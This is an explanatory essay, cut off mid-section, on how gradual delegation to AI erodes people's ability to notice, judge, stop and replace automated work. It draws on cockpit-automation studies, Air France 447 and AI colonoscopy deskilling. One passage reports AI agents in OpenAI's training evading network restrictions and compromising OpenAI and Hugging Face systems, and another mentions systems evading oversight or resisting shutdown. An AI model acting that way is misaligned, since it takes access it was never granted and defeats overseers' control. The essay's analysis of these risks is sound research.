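# Gradual delegation to AI and the loss of the human ability to take back control

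## What taking back control requires

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that people used to handle, while those people remain formally responsible for it. Companies, hospitals, governments and individuals choose to delegate step by step, usually because each step helps. The worry is that they will gradually lose the skills, staff, knowledge and authority needed to check or reverse the system's decisions, and won't notice until they need them. People raised the same worry decades ago about autopilots, automated control rooms and outsourced computer departments.

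Suppose the owner of a small grocery lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) draft the weekly emails to suppliers. The drafts are good, so the owner lets the agent suggest quantities too, and less milk goes to waste. After a few months, the owner lets it place any order under £500 without asking. When the assistant who used to do the buying leaves, the owner doesn't hire a replacement. Each step is reasonable. Two years later, the deliveries start to look odd. The owner could cancel the subscription in a minute, but would then have to open the shop on Monday no longer knowing which dairy delivers before six, what the baker agreed to about returns, or how much customers buy in the week before Easter.

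*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same course on the scale of an economy. Delegation begins with emails and administrative tasks and continues through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" until people can no longer easily unwind the processes they depend on. This is a forecast, and nobody has observed it at that scale. There is some evidence of drift on a smaller scale. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey, conducted for a vendor of control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered agents operating without anyone's approval and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. They warn that these numbers are rough.

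### Using, depending, and being unable to do without

People use a tool when they could do the work without it with little difficulty. They depend on it when doing without it would cause problems such as slower work, higher bills or annoyed customers. They are unable to do without it when nobody could do the work another way soon enough to avoid serious harm. People arguing about AI easily confuse these conditions, partly because they mistake the amount of delegated work for a measure of all three. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes what a person can do, how far the person has come to rely on AI, and how much work the person hands over. A grocer who leaves most orders to an AI agent but does the buying personally one week a month delegates a lot at little risk.

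A theoretical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) helps to show where dependence turns into inability. It describes the change in human capability H (from 0 to 1) when people delegate a share D of the work:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning by doing, which operates only on the share of work that people still do. Learning speeds up as capability grows, peaks at about half capability, and then slows towards the ceiling. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, stands for what training can restore in someone who has almost no skill left. The paper concludes that near zero capability, even removing the AI completely cannot bring the skill back. But under its formula, someone with no skill and no AI still learns at 0.01α, about a twenty-fifth of the top speed, so recovery is very slow rather than impossible.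 Getting from nothing to half capability takes a little over four times as long as getting there from a quarter. In the model, the main obstacle to recovery is time, though the numbers are not estimates of anything real. People can relearn most lost skills eventually, but the grocer needs this one by Monday.

### What "voluntary" and "gradual" exclude

In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means something more dramatic than gradual delegation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on active scenarios, in which systems evade oversight or resist shutdown, rather than passive ones, in which people undermine their own control by relying too much on AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,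 compared definitions and found that they differ even on whether people could regain lost control. They therefore grade losses by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

Voluntary delegation excludes active loss of control, in which AI systems take control that people did not choose to give them. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not chosen to give them that access, whereas the grocer chose to delegate, as does a hospital that buys diagnostic software. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that control is "given away, one delegation at a time". People may still make that choice under pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* stresses that competitors may outpace firms that refuse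 to rely on AI.

The word "gradual" excludes sudden failures that affect people who still know how to work without the system. If the agent had an outage in its first week, the grocer would spend an evening on the telephone. The same outage two years later would reveal that the grocer had already lost the ability to work without the agent. In the extreme case, humanity could lose its influence over society through many such replacements without any AI seizing power, a hypothesis called gradual disempowerment.

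People who lose skill by delegating to AI might respond by delegating more, according to a model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026). In the model, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate more whenever AI-assisted work appears to beat their own. Declining skill makes the AI look better by comparison, which leads to more delegation and less practice. Skill settles at a single level if the share of delegated work is fixed, but at one of two levels, depending on the starting point, if the share responds to performance. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that end in low skill. This result is mathematical rather than observed, but it doesn't depend on anyone making a foolish decision.

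### Four abilities, and what wears them down

Taking back control means noticing that delegated decisions are going wrong, judging them, stopping them, and doing the work some other way, all in time to make a difference. An organisation can lose one of these abilities while keeping the others.

People have to check an AI system's work to notice its failures. Automation complacency is the habit of checking a usually reliable system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Asking people to check more often does not necessarily help. AI agents request permission for so many steps that users keep approving them but stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue.

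Judging means telling whether something odd is wrong, and how badly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers in the OpenAI incident saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, directly weakens this ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

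Judgement also needs knowledge, which people can lose through lack of practice (skill decay, or deskilling) or never acquire because a system did the work they would have learned from (never-skilling). The usual test is unaided performance, or how well people do the task with the system off, but this doesn't measure how well they can correct the system's mistakes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* constructs an example in which two learning histories leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68 per cent, but different coverage of the AI's mistakes. Someone who errs on the same cases as the AI adds nothing as a checker, even with the same score as someone who could correct it.

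Stopping an AI system requires a switch and a person with the authority to use it. The switch is usually the easier part. Lock-in, where leaving a system or supplier is so expensive or difficult that people stay even when they would rather not, can leave that person with formal authority they can't use in practice. It also makes the work harder to do another way, because the supplier may have the data, the contracts and the people who understood the process. Organisations that bring outsourced work back in-house, known as backsourcing, have to rebuild or buy these resources.

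The ability to do the work another way suffers most from skill decay and never-skilling, where people never learn the skill. Never-skilling is probably worse over a long period, because nobody is left who can teach it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) observes that juniors in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the tasks firms are most likely to give to AI agents first.

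A rival supplier, an older program or a second AI could serve as the fallback instead of manual work, provided it would not fail together with the system it replaces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of business use of language models through programming interfaces, so many apparent alternatives may depend on the same few companies.

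Rosenbacke and colleagues define control somewhat differently. A person has it if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and if they stand to lose something by failing to act. Challenging a decision takes standing as well as judgement, since a shop assistant may know that an order is absurd but have nobody to tell. After reversing a decision, a person may still have to do the work another way. The grocer may need to send back forty crates of yoghurt and also find bread for tomorrow. Some actions cannot be reversed, and Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade, a deleted database and a sent email as examples. A person can control such actions only before the system takes them.

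Taking back control also requires someone who is accountable for failing to act, because the ability to intervene does little good if nobody has a reason to use it. The accountable person must also have that ability. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", an arrangement that puts people into a chain of decisions merely to absorb the blame, without meaningful control over the outcome.

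The definition does not require that anybody be able to carry on without the system. That may not matter much for an AI company deciding whether to release a model, since the release can wait, but a hospital or a power company cannot wait in the same way. The European Union's AI Act seems to have the same gap. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, its rules on human oversight require overseers to be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what the system does, but do not address who does the work afterwards.

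### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation wears these abilities down, draws on process plants. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the rest and take over when it fails. Operators are therefore left with the hardest cases, without the routine work that prepared them for these.

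Taking over a process requires skill that is kept in practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be an inexperienced one. That operator steps in only when something has already gone wrong, which is when controlling the plant takes more than average skill. Knowledge fades too, and people build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills, a problem now called never-skilling.

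Even an operator who has kept their skills needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Operators are also expected to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because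 it makes better decisions than they do. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, but conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The five-page paper draws on other people's studies and gives no rate of skill loss or count of accidents. Almost three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) were still looking for the ironies it described, using case studies from three domains, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*

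How well Bainbridge's argument carries over to AI depends on the work. Judging the system's output is often harder with AI, because an essay or a program, unlike a temperature, may have no single correct value to compare it with. But office workers often have more time than control-room operators, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The problems she described will probably be worst where people have to take over quickly.

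### Why most delegation is fine

Chin and colleagues use the examples of matches and calculators to argue that losing a skill can leave a person more capable overall. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people light fires better than their ancestors did because they can buy matches. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. They suggest that delegation is harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill seldom matters. Delegation can also be beneficial, since someone who spends less time on routine execution may become better at supervision, a possibility that *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* takes seriously.

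Specialists are a harder case, since a patient cannot do without a surgeon. But the patient can ask for a second opinion, other surgeons exist, and medical schools keep training more. This is why Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that the health system retains an ability the individual patient lacks. Voters likewise delegate law-making to representatives whose work most of them could not do themselves, but they can vote those representatives out at the next election and choose other candidates.

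Heavy delegation does not by itself show that people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about whole societies, which may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If work becomes slower or more expensive when the AI is switched off, that shows only dependence. Showing a loss of control requires evidence that people could not notice, judge, stop or replace the delegated work in time, and that no colleague, rival supplier or older system within reach could do it for them. It also requires evidence that delegation was the cause, rather than a budget cut or a wave of retirements that would have happened anyway.

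Four questions bring cases as different as a cockpit and a tax office onto the same footing:

- What did people hand over, and why?
- What did they lose?
- What happened when they had to do without?
- What could they have measured beforehand?

The third is the strongest evidence, because claims about lost ability are mostly guesses until somebody switches the system off. The fourth determines whether anyone could have acted sooner. A seeded-error test plants known errors in real work and counts how many the reviewers catch, which measures their ability to notice and judge. To measure whether anybody can still do the job, people can work for a day with the system switched off.

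## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airlines already train pilots in simulators that closely reproduce a particular aircraft, so they can switch off the automation there without endangering anyone. Researchers have used these simulators to test what pilots can still do unaided. They have also spent more than thirty years studying how well people monitor automation that usually works.

### What the computers took over

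On older airliners, pilots constantly scanned the instruments, worked out which control movements would keep the aircraft on course, and made those movements themselves. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the systems that now do most of this. A flight director works out the control movements and displays them as guidance. An autopilot moves the controls, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. Before departure, pilots enter the whole route into a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and resets the navigation equipment at each point along the way. An alerting system identifies equipment failures and recommends a response to many of them. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) attributes these changes to a desire for efficiency and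 safety.

Pilots still set up the automated systems, monitor them, and take over when they fail. Standard procedure also requires pilots to follow what the systems are doing. For example, if the computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own.

Airline pilots still fly by hand, but they may follow a computer's guidance when they do. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) surveyed 30 airline pilots, and 80 per cent strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. A pilot can do this with the flight director on, in which case the computer calculates the movements and the pilot carries them out. When flying on "raw data", the pilot reads the basic instruments and works out the movements without that help. Of the 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues, 11 at least sometimes practised with the autopilot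 off and the flight director on. Only two ever practised with both off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without referring to the computer's course.

### Watching automation that usually works

Pilots who supervise a system have to notice when it fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people worse at this. Across two experiments, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They did tracking and fuel-management tasks manually while watching for system malfunctions that an automated routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the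 constant group were missing far more of the routine's failures than those in the switching group.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier and more detailed report on an experiment of the same design. Twenty-four adults watched four gauges on which 16 faults appeared every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting, and a person had ten seconds to correct each fault it missed. The researchers had told everyone that the automation was unreliable and that they were responsible for what it missed. After the first 40 minutes, people whose automation varied were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People with constant automation started with a lower detection rate, and it stayed low, although both groups had done well when they practised without automation.

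It made no significant difference whether the constant automation was good or bad. People who had to catch seven missed faults every ten minutes did about as poorly as those who had to catch two, even though so many misses gave them ample reason to keep checking. This suggests that people relax when automation behaves the same way for a long time, even if it behaves badly. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between good and bad automation.

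For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant automation improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others. Two hours is too short for anyone to forget how to read a gauge, so they had probably lost a habit of attention rather than a skill. Another experiment in the same report supports this reading, because people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation performed it about as well as before.

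Complacency also depended on having other tasks to do. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So the danger may be greatest when pilots are busy, for example during an approach in bad weather. But faults in these experiments came every minute or so, while a pilot may wait years for a serious one. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

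The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A gradual decline in an automated system's reliability may be harder to notice than a breakdown. In the experiment in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, people judged whether an automated aid had silently become less reliable. Over longer periods of monitoring, people whose aid started at 90 per cent reliability needed a larger decline before they reported a failure than people in the comparison condition did.

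People appear to have more trouble handling failures when more of the task is automated. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments calculated the rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between how much of the task people had handed over and how well they performed. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to resume the work by hand (−0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and several of those found no effect.

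The steepest decline came when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Most participants were students, and none had practised dealing with failures beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. If the result does apply to the cockpit, it matters even for pilots who fly by hand with the flight director on, because the flight director chooses the action and they carry it out.

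### What pilots can still do unaided

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away). They flew some runs with the autopilot, some by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and others by hand on raw data.

The pilots still flew well by hand. The researchers counted errors large enough to matter in flight, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival and approach, the pilots did not make significantly more of these errors by hand than with automation. During the missed approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with only the flight director and autothrottle on, but two of 32 with all the automation off. Casner and colleagues suspect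 that pilots may not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. They could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read off the chart and said aloud. Four didn't set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one of the 16 flew the whole procedure without an error.

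The researchers then secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument failures. One altimeter lagged, one heading indicator gave a false direction, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Share of the 16 pilots who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
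| checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| went off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |

These pilots could notice a failure but were weaker at judging it. Nearly all of them saw that something was odd, but many kept following the faulty instrument when they could have checked a working one at a glance. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall (a loss of lift). Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times.

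The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots spent 20 per cent of their time on thoughts unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that whether pilots keep their thinking skills may depend on how closely they follow the flight while the computer flies it. This is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots and didn't manipulate their attention, so it's also possible that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

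A more basic limitation of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks when they were newly trained, and there was no comparison group that had flown without automation. The evidence that they lost skill is that all 16 remembered thorough training in navigating by beacon. The researchers had also told the simulator co-pilot not to point out problems or offer advice, so a real crew would probably have caught some of the errors.

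### Hand flying and recent practice

Other studies found more erosion in hand flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew an approach by hand on raw data. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson had also found that the performance of pilots of highly automated airliners depended on how much they had flown by hand recently rather than over their careers. An examiner judged a significant proportion of these pilots to be poor at a demanding manual task.

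Most of the apparent conflict between *Flying the Needles* and Casner and colleagues probably comes from what the researchers measured. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while *Flying the Needles* reports average deviations from the path. A pilot can fly measurably less smoothly than before and still stay within limits. Casner and colleagues themselves describe their pilots as a little rusty.

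Gillen applied a stricter test. The 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data in a simulator without a briefing, and a check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 meeting the standard for an American airline transport licence. The average grade fell below 4 on all five, ranging from under 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting to land) to 3.2 for take-off. A grade of 3 still meant that the pilot made minor deviations and promptly corrected them. Unlike *Flying the Needles*, Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large and small airliners, but the groups had only 12 and 18 members.

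The same pilots had rated themselves much more highly. All of them agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Most also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time, but they underestimated how much, and Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on staff to report when they need more practice. Over three-quarters of these pilots believed that they already practised often.

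### Why thinking skills may fade faster than hand skills

The split that Casner and colleagues found had also appeared before cockpits were automated. They describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months, and tested them again. Well-learned control skills survived, but memory for procedures, mental calculation and awareness of position deteriorated significantly. Because the trainees practised neither kind of skill during the break, the study helps to rule out the simplest explanation of the 747 results, which is that those pilots still got some practice with the controls and none with the beacons.

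Research outside aviation has also found that cognitive skills decay more than physical ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what people lose when they stop using a skill. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. Part of this gap arises because researchers scored physical tasks on speed more often than cognitive tasks, and speed declines far less than accuracy. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests this accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Most of the results also came from laboratories rather than workplaces. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, likewise found the least decay in tasks with strong physical and minimal cognitive demands.

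One likely reason is that steering gives a pilot a lot of practice in a single flight. A pilot who holds an aircraft on an approach path makes a long series of small corrections and immediately sees the result of each. The same pilot sets the final approach course only once, and the controls don't feel any different if the pilot forgets. Practice beyond basic competence also makes a skill more automatic, so it depends less on deliberate recall. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Arthur and colleagues expected people to retain continuous tasks, such as tracking, better than fixed sequences of steps. They found the opposite, perhaps because their continuous tasks included many more cognitive ones. The later meta-analysis found that skill at fixed sequences did decay more.

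One advantage of cognitive skills is that people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies that involved such rehearsal, which is partly why they expected cognitive skills to fare worse. A pilot who works out the next turn before the computer makes it is rehearsing mentally, which fits the finding that attentive pilots navigated better.

People lose these skills within months if they don't use them. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results on procedural skills that involve some movement. People who didn't use a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13. According to Casner and colleagues, American rules let pilots fly on instruments for up to six months after they last did so. A pilot who forgot at the average rate would have lost nearly half the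 accuracy gained from training by then, though airline pilots learn these skills far more thoroughly than most people in such studies. The rules were also written for pilots who stop flying, so an airline pilot who flies every week with the computers on easily satisfies them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012. According to a summary in Occupational Health & Safety, *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the three probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings.

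The aircraft pitched up steeply and climbed. According to FlightGlobal's report of the BEA's findings, neither co-pilot called out its speed, pitch, vertical speed or altitude. The aircraft then stalled, and the crew did nothing to recover. AeroSafety World (2012) discusses the possibility that they mistook the stall warnings for false alarms, or the shaking of the airframe for a sign that they were flying too fast.

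This accident is weak evidence that automation erodes flying skill, though people often cite it as proof. The co-pilots had never been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they could not have lost that skill through disuse. The BEA thought that this lack of training probably contributed to their mistakes. The accident fits never-skilling better, since airlines have little reason to teach pilots to fly the cruise by hand when the autopilot normally does it. The BEA also attributed the excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected, as FlightGlobal reports, and it criticised the captain for leaving without clearly assigning roles. A single accident cannot show how much each of these factors mattered, or whether a crew with more manual practice would have coped.

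The Air France 447 accident shows how little time a crew may have. The Independent reported that the descent into the sea took over three minutes, and the crew would have had to notice, judge and correct the problem well before it ended. The simulator results suggest that this crew's confusion was not exceptional. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues faced false airspeed readings at lower altitude, after years of publicity about the accident, and half of them still struggled to resolve the problem.

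In the ten years before Gillen's study, instrument failures at one of the participating airlines twice forced crews to fly on raw data, and both crews landed safely. Pilots who fall below the licence standard can still have enough skill for most emergencies. In the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, the crew's main difficulty seems to have been understanding the automation. The first officer accidentally selected a mode that increased thrust, and the crew later engaged the autopilot without recognising that it was trimming the nose upward.

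### What airlines could measure beforehand

Airlines could have found many of these weaknesses before an accident. Gillen's method requires only a simulator and a check pilot. Pilots get no advance briefing, because they could rehearse a manoeuvre if they knew it was coming. Casner and colleagues used hidden instrument failures, similar to seeded-error tests, to measure whether pilots could judge a fault as well as notice it. An airline that had run the false-airspeed test at cruising altitude before 2009 would have learned how its crews handled the failure that the crew of Air France 447 faced that year.

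Ebbatson found a way to detect a decline earlier. Examiners usually judge hand flying by how closely the aircraft keeps to its path and speed. But a large airliner responds slowly, and one pilot may work the controls much harder than another to hold the same path. Ebbatson analysed how often and how strongly pilots moved the controls, and found differences in skill that the flight path alone did not show. These differences matter in an emergency. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly with little mental effort, which leaves them attention for everything else.

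Counting hours is easier but less informative. Ebbatson and *Flying the Needles* both found that total flying hours are a poor indicator of manual skill. Recent hours on raw data would be a better one, and airlines would have to record them separately from hours flown by hand with the flight director on.

### Safer flying and rare takeovers

The safety record is the strongest argument against worrying about pilots losing skills to automation. Fatal accidents have become far rarer per flight since the early jet age, over the same decades in which airlines automated the cockpit. Much of the improvement came from better engines, weather radar, warning systems and accident investigation rather than autopilots. Still, whatever skill pilots have lost has not outweighed everything else that made flying safer. Even Leonidov, who argues for much more manual practice in *Methods for Preventing the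 Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, accepts that automation reduces workload and improves overall safety.

The usual reply is that an average accident rate doesn't show how well pilots handle the rare situations in which they must take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots without automation face ten dangerous situations per million flights and mishandle one in 100. Automation reduces the dangerous situations to one per million flights, but pilots are now out of practice and mishandle one in 20. Accidents have halved, even though pilots are five times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation. Anyone who looked only at the accident rate would miss this decline in skill and see no reason to pay for training.

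In the invented example, passengers are safer with the automation, so it would be foolish to remove it. They would be safer still if the airline also restored the lost skill, and the case for manual practice rests on that further gain. The size of that gain depends on how often pilots have to take over and how often they fail because they lack practice. Leonidov cites insufficient manual experience as a contributing factor in several accidents and incidents, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

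### Compulsory practice

After the crash of Air France 447, the BEA called for mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude. Its final report contained 41 recommendations on subjects from training to equipment certification. Since March 2019, American rules have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from stalls and other upsets, and to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, as happened on Flight 447.

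On ordinary passenger flights, regulators have relied more on advice. Leonidov lists safety alerts on manual flying that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued to airlines in 2013 and 2017, and a 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path. A 2019 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, proposed training changes to address "automation dependency", and in 2024 international industry and pilot bodies published a second edition of their guide to evidence-based training. Leonidov, who cites accident statistics published in 2025, still argues that airlines need to add more manual flying to both simulator and line training.

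The evidence that practice helps is reasonably good for manual skills. In two studies, pilots with more recent manual flying performed better, and the long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* did worse despite their experience. That study recommends letting crews alternate between long-haul and short-haul flights, which would give them more landings without extra simulator time. But these studies compare pilots who already flew different amounts, so they do not show how much a pilot would gain from a given number of extra approaches or how many accidents the practice would prevent.

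The evidence on judgement is less encouraging. Seven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which teaches pilots to handle those rather than to diagnose unfamiliar ones. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result gives airlines a good reason to vary the failures and not announce them. Casner and colleagues also suggest practising navigation on ordinary computer-based simulators, which are cheaper than full ones. They recommend more active monitoring too, though they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that hardly ever fails.

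Practising on passenger flights carries its own risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had not set the flight director correctly, and when they noticed that they were too high, they switched it off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not stabilise the approach, let the speed fall too far, and landed so hard and with the nose so high that the tail struck the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor. Airlines would want pilots to practise in good weather, but a pilot who is already badly out of practice should probably start in the simulator.

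## Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Simulator tests showed which skills pilots had lost, but the evidence in colonoscopy comes from real patients. Clinics that tried out an AI system examined some patients with it and others without it, and recorded what the doctors found each time.

### A second observer

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss about 22 to 26 per cent of adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026).

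Several companies sell AI systems meant to reduce that share. Developers train a neural network on many labelled colonoscopy images and videos. The network analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that may be a polyp (a growth that is sometimes an adenoma). *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* compares such a system to a continuous "second observer". The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a real polyp, and removes it. Doctors therefore delegate only part of the search, and they should keep looking for polyps themselves.

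Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Nobody yet knows whether the higher rate with AI leads to fewer cancers.

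Results in ordinary practice vary. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no significant difference (40.1 per cent with it, 41.8 per cent without), and stopped using it. Stopping was easy because the doctors had been doing the whole job themselves three months earlier. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a survey of 124 doctors in the US Veterans Affairs health system. About three-quarters of them used AI in more than 80 per cent of their screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

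### Days without AI in four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect those doctors worried about. Four Polish centres had joined a randomised trial of AI and installed the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. It then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

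The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months or so before the AI was installed with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

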